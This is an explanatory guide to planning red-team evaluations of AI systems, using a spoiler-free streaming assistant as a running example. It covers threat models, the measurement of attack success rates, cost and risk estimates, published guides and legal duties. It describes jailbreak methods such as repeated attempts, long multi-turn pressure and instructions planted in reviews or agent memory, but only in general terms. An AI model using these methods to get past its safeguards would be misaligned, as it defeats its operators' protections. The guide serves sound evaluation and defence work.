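# Planning a red-team evaluation of an AI system: cost against outcome, technical feasibility, risk and contingency plans

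## What a red-team evaluation is and what its plan must settle

A red-team evaluation is an authorised, time-limited attempt to make an AI system fail in a stated way, in order to inform a decision. For example, a developer deciding whether to release a chatbot, or a government agency deciding whether to buy one, would want to know how it fails and how hard it is to make it fail. Testers act as attackers and look for inputs that make the system produce or do something it should not. A campaign is one such evaluation, from the first plan to the final report.

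People use the term "red teaming" loosely. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* divides the work into security red teaming, which covers attacks on a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and content red teaming, which covers offensive, unsafe or otherwise unwanted output. *AI Red Teaming*, written by Spring and Bawa for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reserves the term for third-party evaluation, which would exclude NVIDIA's in-house teams. In August 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still asking the public, in its draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, how to define AI testing and evaluation.

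### Benchmarks, field studies and audits

NIST ran several kinds of test side by side in a pilot of its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues tested seven applications from five organisations on three everyday tasks. In one, an assistant had to discuss a television series without revealing the plot. Spoilers stood in for information that matters more, such as personal data or dangerous knowledge.

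The instructions in the pilot report from NIST (2025) show how the methods differ. For model testing, the researchers sent a fixed list of prompts, including a question about Chandler's love interests in *Friends*. For red teaming, they told people to act as adversaries and "break" the assistant's rules. For field testing, people used the assistant to learn about a show they had not finished.

A benchmark is model testing on a larger scale, with fixed prompts and scoring, so that anyone can repeat the test and compare systems. But a developer can train or patch a model against public prompts. For that reason, as NVIDIA points out, a perfect score does not show that a model is secure, although a low score does show that it has weaknesses. Red teamers look for failures that nobody has listed yet.

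According to the AI Research Center's *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, a successful attack shows that testers could make the system fail under the conditions of the test, but not how often anyone else will encounter that failure. A failed attack shows only that this particular search did not find a failure. To learn how often ordinary users run into trouble, a developer can use a field study.

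An auditor checks records, procedures and sometimes the system itself against a standard or a set of promises. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) mentions audits as a separate route to transparency, though an auditor may well read a red-team report as part of the evidence. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming in organisations that build generative AI, describes the boundaries between red teaming, algorithm auditing and content moderation as increasingly blurred.

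### From war games to language models

The name "red team" comes from *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop game adopted by the Prussian army in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government with the Soviet Union as the red team. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Pentagon set up formal red-team units, and its training centres taught officers to challenge assumptions that their colleagues shared.

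Computer security has its own version of red teaming, called penetration testing, which is an authorised attack on a computer system to find its weaknesses. Majumdar and colleagues date the first red teams of the US National Security Agency to the 1980s, but penetration exercises are older. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, reports that exercises against a large number of general-purpose systems had all ended with users getting at information they had no right to see. Saltzer and Schroeder connected the difficulty of preventing this with the "negative quality" of the requirement. A secure system must prevent every unauthorised action, and no number of blocked attempts proves that it will block the next one.

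AI red teaming became widely known in 2023, when the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest exercise of its kind up to then. A US government order, since rescinded, required developers to share the results of red-team safety tests, according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024). Majumdar and colleagues think the practice has lost part of its military original, because military red teams questioned a plan before anyone carried it out, while AI red teams mostly probe a finished model for flaws. Spring and Bawa would prefer to make AI red teaming part of the testing routines that software engineers have used for four decades. A planner can accept both points, since the first concerns which questions a red team asks and the second concerns how to organise the work.

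### Work factor

If skilled testers nearly always get in, their success is a poor measure of how well a system's builders have defended it. Security engineers have an older measure called the work factor, which is the effort an attacker must spend to succeed. The designer compares that effort with the resources of a likely attacker, so a lock that takes an hour to pick is good enough for a garden shed but not for a bank.

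Saltzer and Schroeder listed the work factor principle with reservations, which Smith (2012) explains in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*. Work factor suits passwords and encryption keys, where an attacker guesses and an engineer can count the guesses. But attackers in the 1970s often got in by finding a flaw, which takes no obvious number of tries. Practitioners have since applied the idea to flaws too, although Smith warns that different kinds of effort often can't be compared directly. For red teams, *Identify Relevant Target Metrics* (2008), from the US national laboratory Sandia, includes a class of metrics for the capability and commitment an attack demands.

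*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies work factor to language models. It describes two hypothetical models that receive the same request for a defamatory article. One complies at once, and the other refuses nine times before complying on the tenth try. A test that allows ten tries scores both as total failures. The paper's measurements include real cases close to this. One family of attack succeeded within ten steps in 99% of trials on a very small model and in 94% on a larger model of the same series, but needed nearly three times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate on the larger one. Computation can be converted into hours or dollars, which an attacker would weigh.

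### The basic terms in one example

Suppose a streaming service commissions a red-team campaign before launching the spoiler-free assistant. The campaign needs a *threat model*, a statement of who might attack, what they want, and what access, skill, time and money they have. The attacker could be a fan with an ordinary account, no technical training and a free evening, who wants to know how a series ends. The campaign would need a separate threat model for a rival company with engineers and a copy of the model, because the same assistant might resist the fan's attempts but fail against the rival's within minutes. Sandia's *Red Team Methodology* describes adversaries by their knowledge, access, resources, motivation and appetite for risk. Without a written threat model, nobody can tell afterwards which attackers the red team failed to imitate.

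A *safeguard* is a technical measure meant to stop harmful output or action. The streaming service might train its model to refuse questions about endings, or put a filter between the model and the viewer. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, such as a message that gets the assistant to reveal an ending. NIST also counted it as a violation when an assistant refused to share information the viewer was entitled to, such as the names of an actor's other shows.

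The *judge* is the person or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts, or of goals, on which an attack succeeded under stated conditions. Choosing attempts or goals can change the figure greatly. Suppose the testers make twenty attempts at each of ten plot secrets, and twelve attempts obtain a spoiler, spread over six of the secrets. The rate is 6% of attempts (12 out of 200) and 60% of goals (6 out of 10). Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that published rates reflect goals, despite the name, and that researchers often leave unclear how they got from attempts to goals.

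### Why AI changes the planning

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same message can fail on one try and succeed on the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, repeating each request under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (the setting that controls how random the word choice is). Larsen then sorted the replies into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got replies in more than one category.

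Those figures need some discounting. Requests for copyrighted text, whose harm is disputed, were by far the least stable, and some of the changes came from errors by the judge. Results from models of this size are also weak evidence about the largest ones. But simple arithmetic supports the same conclusion. If a message has a 1% chance of succeeding on each independent try, its chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%, as Chouldechova and colleagues calculate. A plan that doesn't set the number of tries therefore leaves the result undetermined.

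Testers also cannot try every possible input, because text can be reworded endlessly. One successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but the strength of the evidence from a clean result depends on how rare the failure is. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of a test of 520 independent prompts that finds no failures. That result shifts the odds towards a failure rate of 0.5% rather than 1% by a factor of about 14. It shifts the odds towards 0.05% rather than 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3, which is hardly worth paying for.

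The plan must also settle what counts as a successful attack. If an application must not reveal spoilers, for example, it may be unclear whether saying that a character "has a difficult final season" breaks the rule. In 111 of 741 decisions on whether an application had broken its rules, NIST's annotators said they could not tell. Confident judges can also be wrong in ways that distort comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that each fail half the time, with a judge that is right on 80% of the replies from each. If the judge's mistakes are mostly false alarms on one system and missed failures on the other, the measured failure rates can come out at 60% and 46% on average. A buyer would then pick the second system even though both fail equally often.

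Spring and Bawa object that none of this is peculiar to AI, since ordinary programs also misbehave unpredictably. They cite the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine with a software timing fault that was hard to reproduce and led to several deaths in the 1980s. They are right that software engineers have long experience with intermittent faults, and a planner should borrow from it. The comparison is weakest on judgement. Reasonable people disagree about whether a reply gives the plot away, but not about whether a patient received a lethal dose, so a campaign has to budget for settling such disagreements.

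### What the plan must estimate

Planning starts with the decision the evaluation will inform, before any estimates are made. The AI Research Center recommends that the planner name that decision and the person who owns it, then specify the exact system under test, including its model version, filters, connected tools and memory. Feffer and colleagues add the specific vulnerability that testers are looking for and the criteria for success. Published planning guides list many more items, but without these a campaign can produce an alarming transcript that nobody knows how to use.

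The planner then has to estimate the campaign's input-output ratio, which compares the useful findings expected from it, or the loss they would avert, with the staff, computing and time it uses. If the streaming service would launch its assistant on Friday whatever the testers found, even a small campaign needs a justification other than its effect on the launch.

Technical feasibility is whether a given attacker, or a tester standing in for one, could carry out an attack with the assumed access, skill, time and money. It also limits what the campaign can test. For example, testers who receive the model without its filters can't find out whether the filters work.

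The plan must also estimate risk, which NIST defines as a combination of how probable an event is and how serious its consequences are. Estimates can be wrong, so the plan also needs a contingency plan that lists foreseeable problems, each with a trigger, a response and a person responsible. For instance, if a tester at the streaming service finds a real customer's viewing history, she stops, secures the record and calls the privacy officer, who decides whether work resumes. The contingency plan accompanies the rules of engagement, the written agreement on what testers may do, to which systems, when, and who can stop them.

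Reports often conflate two costs that appear in these estimates. *Tester's cost* is the staff, computing, access and time that the evaluation uses. *Attacker's cost* is what an attacker would need to succeed, and it measures the strength of the defence. Suppose the red team reports that it got the ending out "after three weeks". Those weeks include meetings, write-ups and time spent on secrets the testers failed to extract. A fan who later reads the winning message on a forum needs thirty seconds, while an attacker without the testers' experience or access might need months. The three weeks belong in the budget, but they are evidence about the defence only after someone has worked out which of those hours an attacker would also need.

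The plan must also separate two kinds of risk. *System risk* is the expected harm from the system once it is in use, and reducing it is usually the reason for the campaign. *Test risk* is the harm the evaluation itself might cause: testers may expose private data, trigger a connected tool that sends real messages, spend weeks reading disturbing material, or let a working jailbreak leak. A planner can lower test risk by testing an isolated copy with invented customers and no live connections. Each of these changes also makes the copy less like the product viewers will use, so the streaming service learns less about system risk.

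## What the published planning guides ask for

Several public guides can help with planning a red-team campaign. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) has the longest procedure, with fifteen steps for companies that develop or provide systems built on language models. OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, publishes the *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025). Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024) is a non-binding discussion paper from the UK's online safety regulator. In the US, NIST publishes a generative AI profile of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), which replaced a draft from earlier that year.

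The guides largely agree on the order of the work but give much less help with the estimates a plan needs. Only Ofcom calculates the staff time an example campaign would take. Planners mostly have to rely on expert judgement to estimate the chance that an attack will succeed.

### From proposal to follow-up

In step 1 of the Japanese procedure, the system's manager or the security department proposes the exercise to management, setting out the purpose, threats, schedule, team and estimated cost. Once management agrees, the system's manager finds the money, people and tools (step 2). A company without enough skilled staff can hire outsiders. The Japan AI Safety Institute advises a contract with them that protects confidential information, bans subcontracting and settles who is liable if the exercise causes problems. Whoever leads the attacks must be independent of the system's manager.

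The team then writes the plan (step 3), starting with how much the testers will know. In black-box testing they know nothing about the system's internals, like an outside attacker, while in white-box testing they have its design and perhaps the model's internal values. The choice often depends on who built each part. If the streaming service from the previous section rents its language model from another company, its testers can normally attack the model only from outside, though they can read the code of any filter the service wrote itself.

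The team also chooses where to test. Attacks on the live service can slow it down for customers, and a system that learns from its users may also learn from the attacks. Testing on a separate copy avoids both problems but is less realistic. The plan should also state whether testers need only show that an attack could work or must carry it through to the end.

Before the attacks start, the team arranges accounts, access and logs, and warns the people who run affected systems (step 4). An exercise can flood those people with alerts, so the institute suggests asking them to switch off some of the monitoring. This conflicts with its recommendation to record in the results report whether the system's operator noticed successful attacks (step 12). If the streaming service wants to know whether its staff would notice an attack, it has to leave the monitoring on for at least part of the campaign.

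After agreeing on what to do in an emergency (step 5), the team writes what the institute calls a risk scenario, which describes what could go wrong, where, and whom it would hurt (step 6). An attack scenario (step 7) adds how an attacker would bring it about. For the streaming service, a risk scenario might be that viewers learn the ending of a new series before it airs. In one possible attack scenario, a viewer gradually gets the assistant to break its rules over a long conversation, and in another, a viewer plants instructions in a review that the assistant later reads.

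Testing (step 8) has three rounds. Testers first run a large collection of known attacks against the language model, mostly with automated tools. This round produces many false alarms, so experts have to check the apparent successes by hand. In the second round, testers adapt the attacks that worked to the particular system, and in the third they try them on the whole system, including its filters and databases. Testers keep records throughout (step 9), and afterwards the company closes their temporary accounts and restores any defences it had relaxed (step 10).

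The last five steps cover reporting and repair. The red team analyses the results and writes a factual report, and then the system's manager writes a final report on the business impact and possible remedies. This weakens the independence the institute insists on earlier, because the person whose launch may be delayed writes the version that management reads. Management can avoid this by asking for both reports. The system's manager then draws up a repair plan, and the company later checks whether the repairs worked, with another round of red teaming if necessary.

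Ofcom condenses all this into four steps: plan the exercise, run it, analyse the results and act on them. OWASP instead divides the work by the part of the system under test. Testers look first at the model, then at the filters and instructions around it, then at the rest of the software, and finally at how people and other programs use the output. A planner can take the sequence from the Japanese guide and use OWASP's layers to check that the scenarios cover more than the model.

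OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page also lists a newer manual with eight phases. The manual was open for public comment in July 2026, according to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to it. In one phase, the team tests whether an attack can outlast a single conversation, for instance by corrupting the memory of an AI agent (a system that can take actions with software tools). In the last phase, the team turns successful attacks into automatic tests for later versions of the system.

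### Estimating the cost

The Japanese procedure calls for an estimated cost in step 1 and a budget in step 2, but gives no method for calculating either. OWASP advises companies to start small, with the applications that matter most to the business or handle sensitive data. That limits spending, but neither the quick-start steps nor the strategy chapter of its guide gives a cost for the work.

Ofcom comes closest to an estimate. It imagines a large social media service, used mostly by children, that wants to add a chatbot and first tests whether the chatbot produces eating disorder content. Testers write prompts by hand, use a language model to expand them into a set of 10,000, and let automated classifiers sort the replies. Ofcom puts this at 143 person-days for a team of one AI specialist, one specialist in the harm and ten technologists.

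Of the 143 days, 43 go to assembling the team, setting objectives and developing scenarios, 55 to running the attacks, and 45 to analysis and the report. More than 60% of the staff time therefore falls outside the attacks, and a planner who budgets only for attack time will run out of money long before the report.

Ofcom's estimate is in days of work, without pay rates, and excludes the cost of repairs. It also excludes computing, which Ofcom expects to be a minor expense for most services because they already have suitable machines. The exercise would need at least four A100 graphics processors, so a small company without them would have to add the cost of renting them. The estimate assumes a first campaign on one kind of harm, and Ofcom expects later campaigns to cost less.

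Ofcom found only partial cost figures for real campaigns because no company had published its full costs. Meta used 350 red teamers for Llama 2, including about 20 employees. Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers $15 to $20 an hour over eight months. OpenAI invited 50 experts to test GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours each, apparently at about $100 an hour. At that rate, their fees would total $50,000 to $200,000, excluding computing, repairs and OpenAI staff time. All these campaigns took place in 2023 or earlier and tested much simpler systems than today's agents, so they are a weak basis for a current budget.

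Snap, the company behind Snapchat, gave outside hackers a list of about a hundred kinds of forbidden picture and offered a reward for each weakness they found in its image features. This approach pays for findings instead of hours, but a planner can't tell from a small bill alone whether the system is strong or the hackers lost interest.

### Judging whether an attack is feasible

In step 6 of the Japanese procedure, data scientists and security staff judge how feasible each attack is and what an attacker would need. In an annex to the guide, the Japan AI Safety Institute rates attacks on an optional scale from 1 (hard) to 3 (easy), based on the skill, tools and access they require. The scale leaves out the attacker's time and money, and its ratings cannot be converted into probabilities.

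The skill an attack requires is also hard to judge in advance. Ofcom quotes a member of Snap's AI safety team who was surprised that many of the hackers knew little about AI but still got around the company's filters through creativity and persistence. A planner who assumed that only AI experts could carry out those attacks would have left them out of the campaign.

Because language models answer partly at random, the institute recommends trying the same attack several times, but it does not say how many. In OWASP's example, the tester should flag a prompt as a potential weakness if it succeeds after 15 attempts. In a test of 15 independent tries, an attack that works one time in five would succeed at least once about 96% of the time, but the one-in-a-hundred attack from the previous section would do so only 14% of the time. The planner therefore has to decide the lowest failure rate that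 matters before choosing the number of tries. OWASP's newer manual, as NeuralTrust describes it, includes a measure called pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries.

One expert told Ofcom that companies are less likely to fix a weakness that appears only after lengthy prompting, such as more than 20 exchanges, because ordinary users do not behave that way. This is reasonable if the worry is a child coming across harmful content by accident, but it is a poor rule for deliberate misuse, because attackers may spend hours trying to get past a safeguard. Ofcom notes that testers often cannot match them.

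Testers can save some of that time by starting with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. OWASP suggests this kind of "assumed-breach" test for systems that are deeply embedded in a business. It gives testers more time to find out how much damage an intruder could do, but it does not test how hard it is to get in, so the report should not present the testers' success as evidence that an outsider could do the same.

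### Choosing and rating the risks

No campaign can test everything, so OWASP recommends starting with applications that handle sensitive data or guide important business decisions, and considering what each one can do. An assistant that can only summarise plots needs less attention than one that can also issue refunds. When it announced the guide, OWASP (2025) suggested that operators of public chatbots focus on prompt injection (input that overrides the system's instructions) and that companies with valuable intellectual property focus on leaks.

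OWASP also lists the NIST profile among the main references for deciding what a campaign should cover. The profile directs planners to consider the stage of the system's life, the source of the risk, and whether it concerns the model, the infrastructure or the wider ecosystem. These distinctions help a team notice what it has overlooked, but they do not rank the risks.

The Japanese annex does include a ranking. The Japan AI Safety Institute adds the feasibility score to an impact score, also from 1 to 3. A total of 5 or 6 counts as high risk, 3 or 4 as medium, and 2 as low. The institute offers this only as an example. A serious weakness is that a difficult attack that shuts down the entire system scores 4 (1 + 3), the same as an easy attack that slows it down for a while (3 + 1), though few managers would want to treat the two alike.

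The annex also reproduces a sample worksheet for a company's internal chatbot, with seven risk scenarios. In one of them, employees use the chatbot to read documents they have no right to open. The worksheet rates the impact of this scenario as high, but it lowers the feasibility rating because the environment did not manage access rights, and postpones the test. That is a sensible reason not to run the test there, but it doesn't show that the leak is unlikely in a system that does manage access rights. The main guide's partial remedy is to list high-risk scenarios in the report even when the team decides against running them.

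The choice of team affects which risks its members think of. The NIST profile, which OWASP quotes on this point, links the quality of red teaming to the team's background and expertise. Ofcom gives the example of ActiveFence, a company whose specialists in subjects such as child safety and hate speech wrote more than 20,000 prompts in seven languages. Their Bengali prompts used a particular nationalist movement's phrases, which a team working only in English would probably not have known.

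Ofcom also recommends setting a safety threshold, such as an attack success rate above which the company will treat the model as unsafe, but gives no method for choosing the figure. A threshold means little on its own because testers can raise or lower the rate by changing the mix of prompts. The plan should specify the prompts, or at least the rules for writing them, along with the threshold.

### Preparing for trouble

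The Japanese guide is the most specific about emergencies. The Japan AI Safety Institute advises the team to agree before the attacks start on the expected damage, the criteria for stopping or continuing, and how to repair unexpected faults (step 5). It also advises the team to prepare for a real attack during the exercise, which staff might otherwise mistake for part of it, and to report urgent weaknesses at once instead of waiting for the final report. The institute gives no examples of stopping criteria, so each company has to write its own.

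OWASP includes emergency procedures, incident response and rollback (returning the system to an earlier state) in its rules of engagement, but only as headings for the company to fill in. Ofcom pays more attention to the testers. One interviewee said that red teamers often reach a "saturation point" after 20 hours of reviewing content, which is a reason to rotate them as well as look after them. Ofcom also advises companies to keep the option of cancelling a release. For the streaming service, that means not advertising a launch date until it has the results.

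The table compares the three guides that set out how to run a campaign.

| | Japan AI Safety Institute | OWASP | Ofcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Calls for an estimate and a budget, without a method | Start small, with critical applications | Example of 143 person-days, without computing or repairs |
| Feasibility | Expert judgement, with an optional three-level scale | Repeated tries, with 15 as an example | Scenarios for ordinary use and misuse, without ratings |
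| Risk | Feasibility plus impact, as an example | Sensitivity of the data and powers of the application | A safety threshold, without a method for setting it |
| Contingency | Stopping criteria, escalation and repair | Headings for emergencies and rollback | Care for testers and the option to cancel a launch |

### What the law requires

These guides are voluntary, but the European Union legally requires some companies to carry out adversarial testing. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A streaming service that builds an assistant on someone else's model would not normally count as the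 provider, so this duty would fall on the model's developer.

The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to giving evaluation teams adequate time, computing, model access and qualified staff. A planner at such a company should therefore record what the testers received as well as what they found. Two days with a heavily filtered version of the model would be hard to defend as adequate, even if the testers found no problems.

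British law is less direct. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires social media and search services to assess the risks of generative AI features that fall under the Act and to take proportionate steps to reduce them. In its 2024 paper, Ofcom encouraged these services to consider red teaming but did not formally recommend it, and said it might add a recommendation to its codes of practice later.

A contract can also require testing. OWASP cites Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, under which Microsoft defends customers against copyright claims over the output of its AI products. To benefit, start-ups must run red-team exercises covering security, copyright problems and harmful content. A planner should check such terms early, because they may determine part of the campaign's scope before anyone discusses risk.

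The law can also forbid a test. In the UK it is a crime to make or possess child sexual abuse material, so testers who directly test whether a model can produce it risk prosecution. Ofcom mentions a suggestion from the child-safety organisation Thorn to test related capabilities separately and infer from the results whether the model could produce such material. It advises companies to consult a lawyer if they are unsure what the law allows.

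## Choosing the question and defining success

A red-team campaign usually starts from a worry, such as "the assistant might give away endings". That is too vague to test because it doesn't specify who would get the ending out, from which version of the assistant, or how bad a leak would have to be to count. The planner has to turn the worry into a question with a definite answer, and agree in advance on what each answer would mean for the decision.

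### From a worry to a question

At the streaming service, the head of product must decide whether to launch the assistant before the finale of a popular series airs. A different decision would need a different test. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* gives the example of a government agency that is considering a limited pilot and needs to know whether the system protects certain information under plausible misuse. A procurement team may instead want to check a vendor's claim about one safeguard, and researchers may want to find unfamiliar failures to build a benchmark from later. A month of testing that satisfies one of these groups could be useless to the others.

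The threat model from the first section is a fan with an ordinary account and a free evening. The planner should express that evening as a fixed number of attempts, say ten at each plot secret. Otherwise the result depends on how patient the testers are.

The plan should record the model version, filters, memory, tools, the assistant's standing instructions, the databases it reads and what the user's account allows. If the model's supplier won't disclose one of these, the testers should report the gap as a limitation rather than guess.

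Then, before anyone sees a result, the team writes down what counts as a spoiler and how judges will settle disagreements. Success can be a matter of degree. When Anthropic published a draft framework for jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model, it noted that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading a jailbreak by the capability it gives an attacker, its breadth and its ease of use. The streaming service could grade spoilers in a similar way. A short message that gets the ending of any series out of the assistant deserves a higher grade than a two-hour conversation that reveals the fate of one minor character.

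The finished question might read: "Can a viewer with an ordinary account get release candidate 4 (filter on, memory off) to reveal any of 50 unaired plot lines, given up to ten attempts at each?" The head of product adds that she will postpone the launch if more than two plot lines leak.

### What a result can support

If the testers extract three endings, they have shown that an attacker could do the same under the test conditions, so the launch is postponed under the agreed rule. Estimating how many viewers would see a spoiler would require a field study. NIST likewise stated that the red teaming in its 51-person pilot was not meant to mimic real use.

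If the testers extract nothing, the result is evidence about the attacks they tried, and other attacks may still work. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of an AI coding agent that found an attack success rate of 0.00% over 72 scenarios, each run ten times. A researcher using a targeted attack then succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small sample. Both figures can be accurate. Repeating each scenario made the result more reliable for those 72 scenarios but did not test any others. A planner worried about inventive attackers should therefore spend money on a wider variety of attacks before paying for repeated runs.

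Results also go out of date. A new model version, filter or database can allow an attack that failed in testing to succeed, so the report should give the system version and test date for each result.

### When two success rates are comparable

Many decisions depend on a comparison, such as when a developer wants to know whether a new filter has made the assistant safer, or a buyer wants to know which of two products leaks less. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that published attack success rates often can't support such comparisons. They draw an analogy with medicine, where no sensible researcher would compare the two-year survival rate for a new treatment with the three-year rate for the old one.

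A comparison between two attack success rates is valid if it meets two conditions. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure what the team says it measures (measurement validity). To meet these conditions, a team needs a threat model that specifies what counts as success, which goals attackers might pursue, and what constraints and resources they have. The team must also specify how the results of individual attempts determine the verdict on each goal. A precise definition of failure isn't enough, because it may have nothing to do with safety. For example, judges could perfectly apply a rule that counts any reply containing the word "hibiscus" as a failure.

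One of the paper's examples of an invalid comparison is from Huang and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own attack and 0.31 for an older one. Both attacks targeted a version of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model. For each harmful request, the new attack generated 392 replies, eight at each of 49 settings that control how randomly the model chooses words, and a scoring model picked the most promising reply for the judge. The older attack searched at length for effective wording but then got only one reply per request. The new attack could therefore have a higher success rate even if each of its attempts was less likely to succeed.

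Chouldechova and colleagues ran a similar experiment on two Llama 2 models to see how much the settings mattered. The success rate for a single attempt stayed near 0.2 under nearly all of them, but the rate for the best of 49 attempts rose as the replies became more random. Greater randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it gave some previously hopeless requests a small chance on each attempt, often enough for at least one of 49 to succeed.

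Repeating a plain request can work about as well as an elaborate attack. Chu and colleagues gave 17 kinds of attack about 50 tries per request but tried the plain, undisguised request only once as a baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain requests 50 tries as well, with the model set to give highly random replies, and 83% of the requests succeeded on a Llama 2 model. The best of the 17 attacks had reached 88% on that model, and most of the others less than 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. Results from these old models are also a poor guide to how current ones would score, but testers who try a sophisticated attack should still send the plain request the same number of times as a control.

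A rate can also mislead if the test requests don't match the threat. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were meant to violate AI companies' usage policies. Depending on the model, 31% to 52% of them "succeeded" on one plain try, but not all of the requests were harmful. Some asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests about political activities and judged that an answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, might do so in seven, and would not in two. Several only asked whether the model *could* do something forbidden. Judges distort rates further when they make different mistakes on different systems, as the first section explained.

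The same caution applies to a report that ranks a system's weaknesses by topic. If the spoiler requests are easy and the privacy requests are hard, a higher rate for spoilers may reflect only that difference in difficulty.

Teams can rarely repair these problems afterwards unless they have kept a detailed record of every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the existing logs were not enough. They also accept that much red teaming doesn't need a rate. One genuine leak of the finale is worth reporting whatever the rate.

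### The same transcripts, counted differently

Suppose the streaming service tests two versions of its assistant, with ten attempts to extract each of ten plot secrets, giving 100 transcripts per version. Version A leaks three secrets nearly every time, for a total of 25 leaks, and never leaks the other seven. Version B leaks seven secrets, four of them once and three of them twice, for a total of 10 leaks. The table gives the share of secrets that an attacker would obtain with one, three or ten attempts at each. The figures for three attempts are averages over every possible choice of three transcripts from the ten.

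| Attempts at each secret | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 3 | 30% | 28% |
| 10 | 30% | 70% |

Version A looks more than twice as bad as version B on single attempts, but B looks more than twice as bad on the best of ten. Both counts are correct. A viewer who asks one careless question is more likely to get a spoiler from A, while a fan who spends an evening trying will get more secrets out of B. The head of product is worried about the fan, so she should use the bottom row.

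The reversal occurs because the two rates average different quantities. If secret *i* leaks on a single attempt with probability *pᵢ*, the single-attempt rate estimates the average of *pᵢ*, and the best-of-*K* rate estimates the average of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᴷ. The best-of-*K* rate therefore depends on whether the leaks cluster on a few secrets, which you can't tell from the single-attempt rate. In version A, 25% of attempts succeed, but only 30% of the secrets leak within ten attempts, compared with about 94% if all ten secrets were equally easy to extract.

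Such reversals occur in real tests too. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) shows that the ranking of attack methods can change as the number of attempts grows. Because attackers can automate their attempts, the paper recommends measuring risk by the success rate at a large number of attempts, and it offers a way to predict that rate from a small test. The recommendation applies less well to a service that locks an account after a few refusals.

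Gray Swan, a company that evaluates AI models, publishes its safety test results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Its misuse tests measure the "chance of a break within one attempt". In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% on the chemical misuse test and 2.9% on the biological misuse test. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% and 6.2%. Gray Swan has scored 54 models on each test and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. A buyer can reasonably use the scores to compare how models resist Gray Swan's attacks on one try, but can't use them to work out the risk from persistent attackers, for the same reason that 25% doesn't become 94% in version A.

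Gray Swan also runs public competitions, and one set of results shows how much the success rate depends on what is counted. The 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% of the attempts produced a break. Gray Swan counts each message as an attempt, so a 20-message conversation that ends in one break counts as one success in 20 attempts. Counted by person, 1,179 participants, or 26%, found at least one break. A planner who picked five participants at random would have had a 22% chance of choosing none who had found a break. Some participants may have sent only a few messages, so a hired team would probably do better, but finding no breaks can still reflect the choice of testers.

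### How instructions affect what testers find

The planner's instructions also influence the result. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words, and some never explained what would count as harmful.

To measure the effect, the researchers took instructions that five organisations, including Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, had used with human testers. They had an AI model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of precision, which produced 45 sets. The same model then acted as the tester, writing 100 attacks from each set and refining them with the same automated method against five target models. Of the 22,500 attacks,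 20,812 produced usable results, which a different AI model judged.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Precision about the harm | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The effect of precision depended on the type of harm, which the averages don't show. As the instructions became more precise about physical harm or harm to autonomy, the success rate fell. For psychological harm, the most precise instructions had the highest success rate, at 22.7%. On the largest target model, precise wording about physical harm cut the rate from 13.9% to about 5%, which Feffer and colleagues attribute to stronger refusals when an attack names a severe harm.

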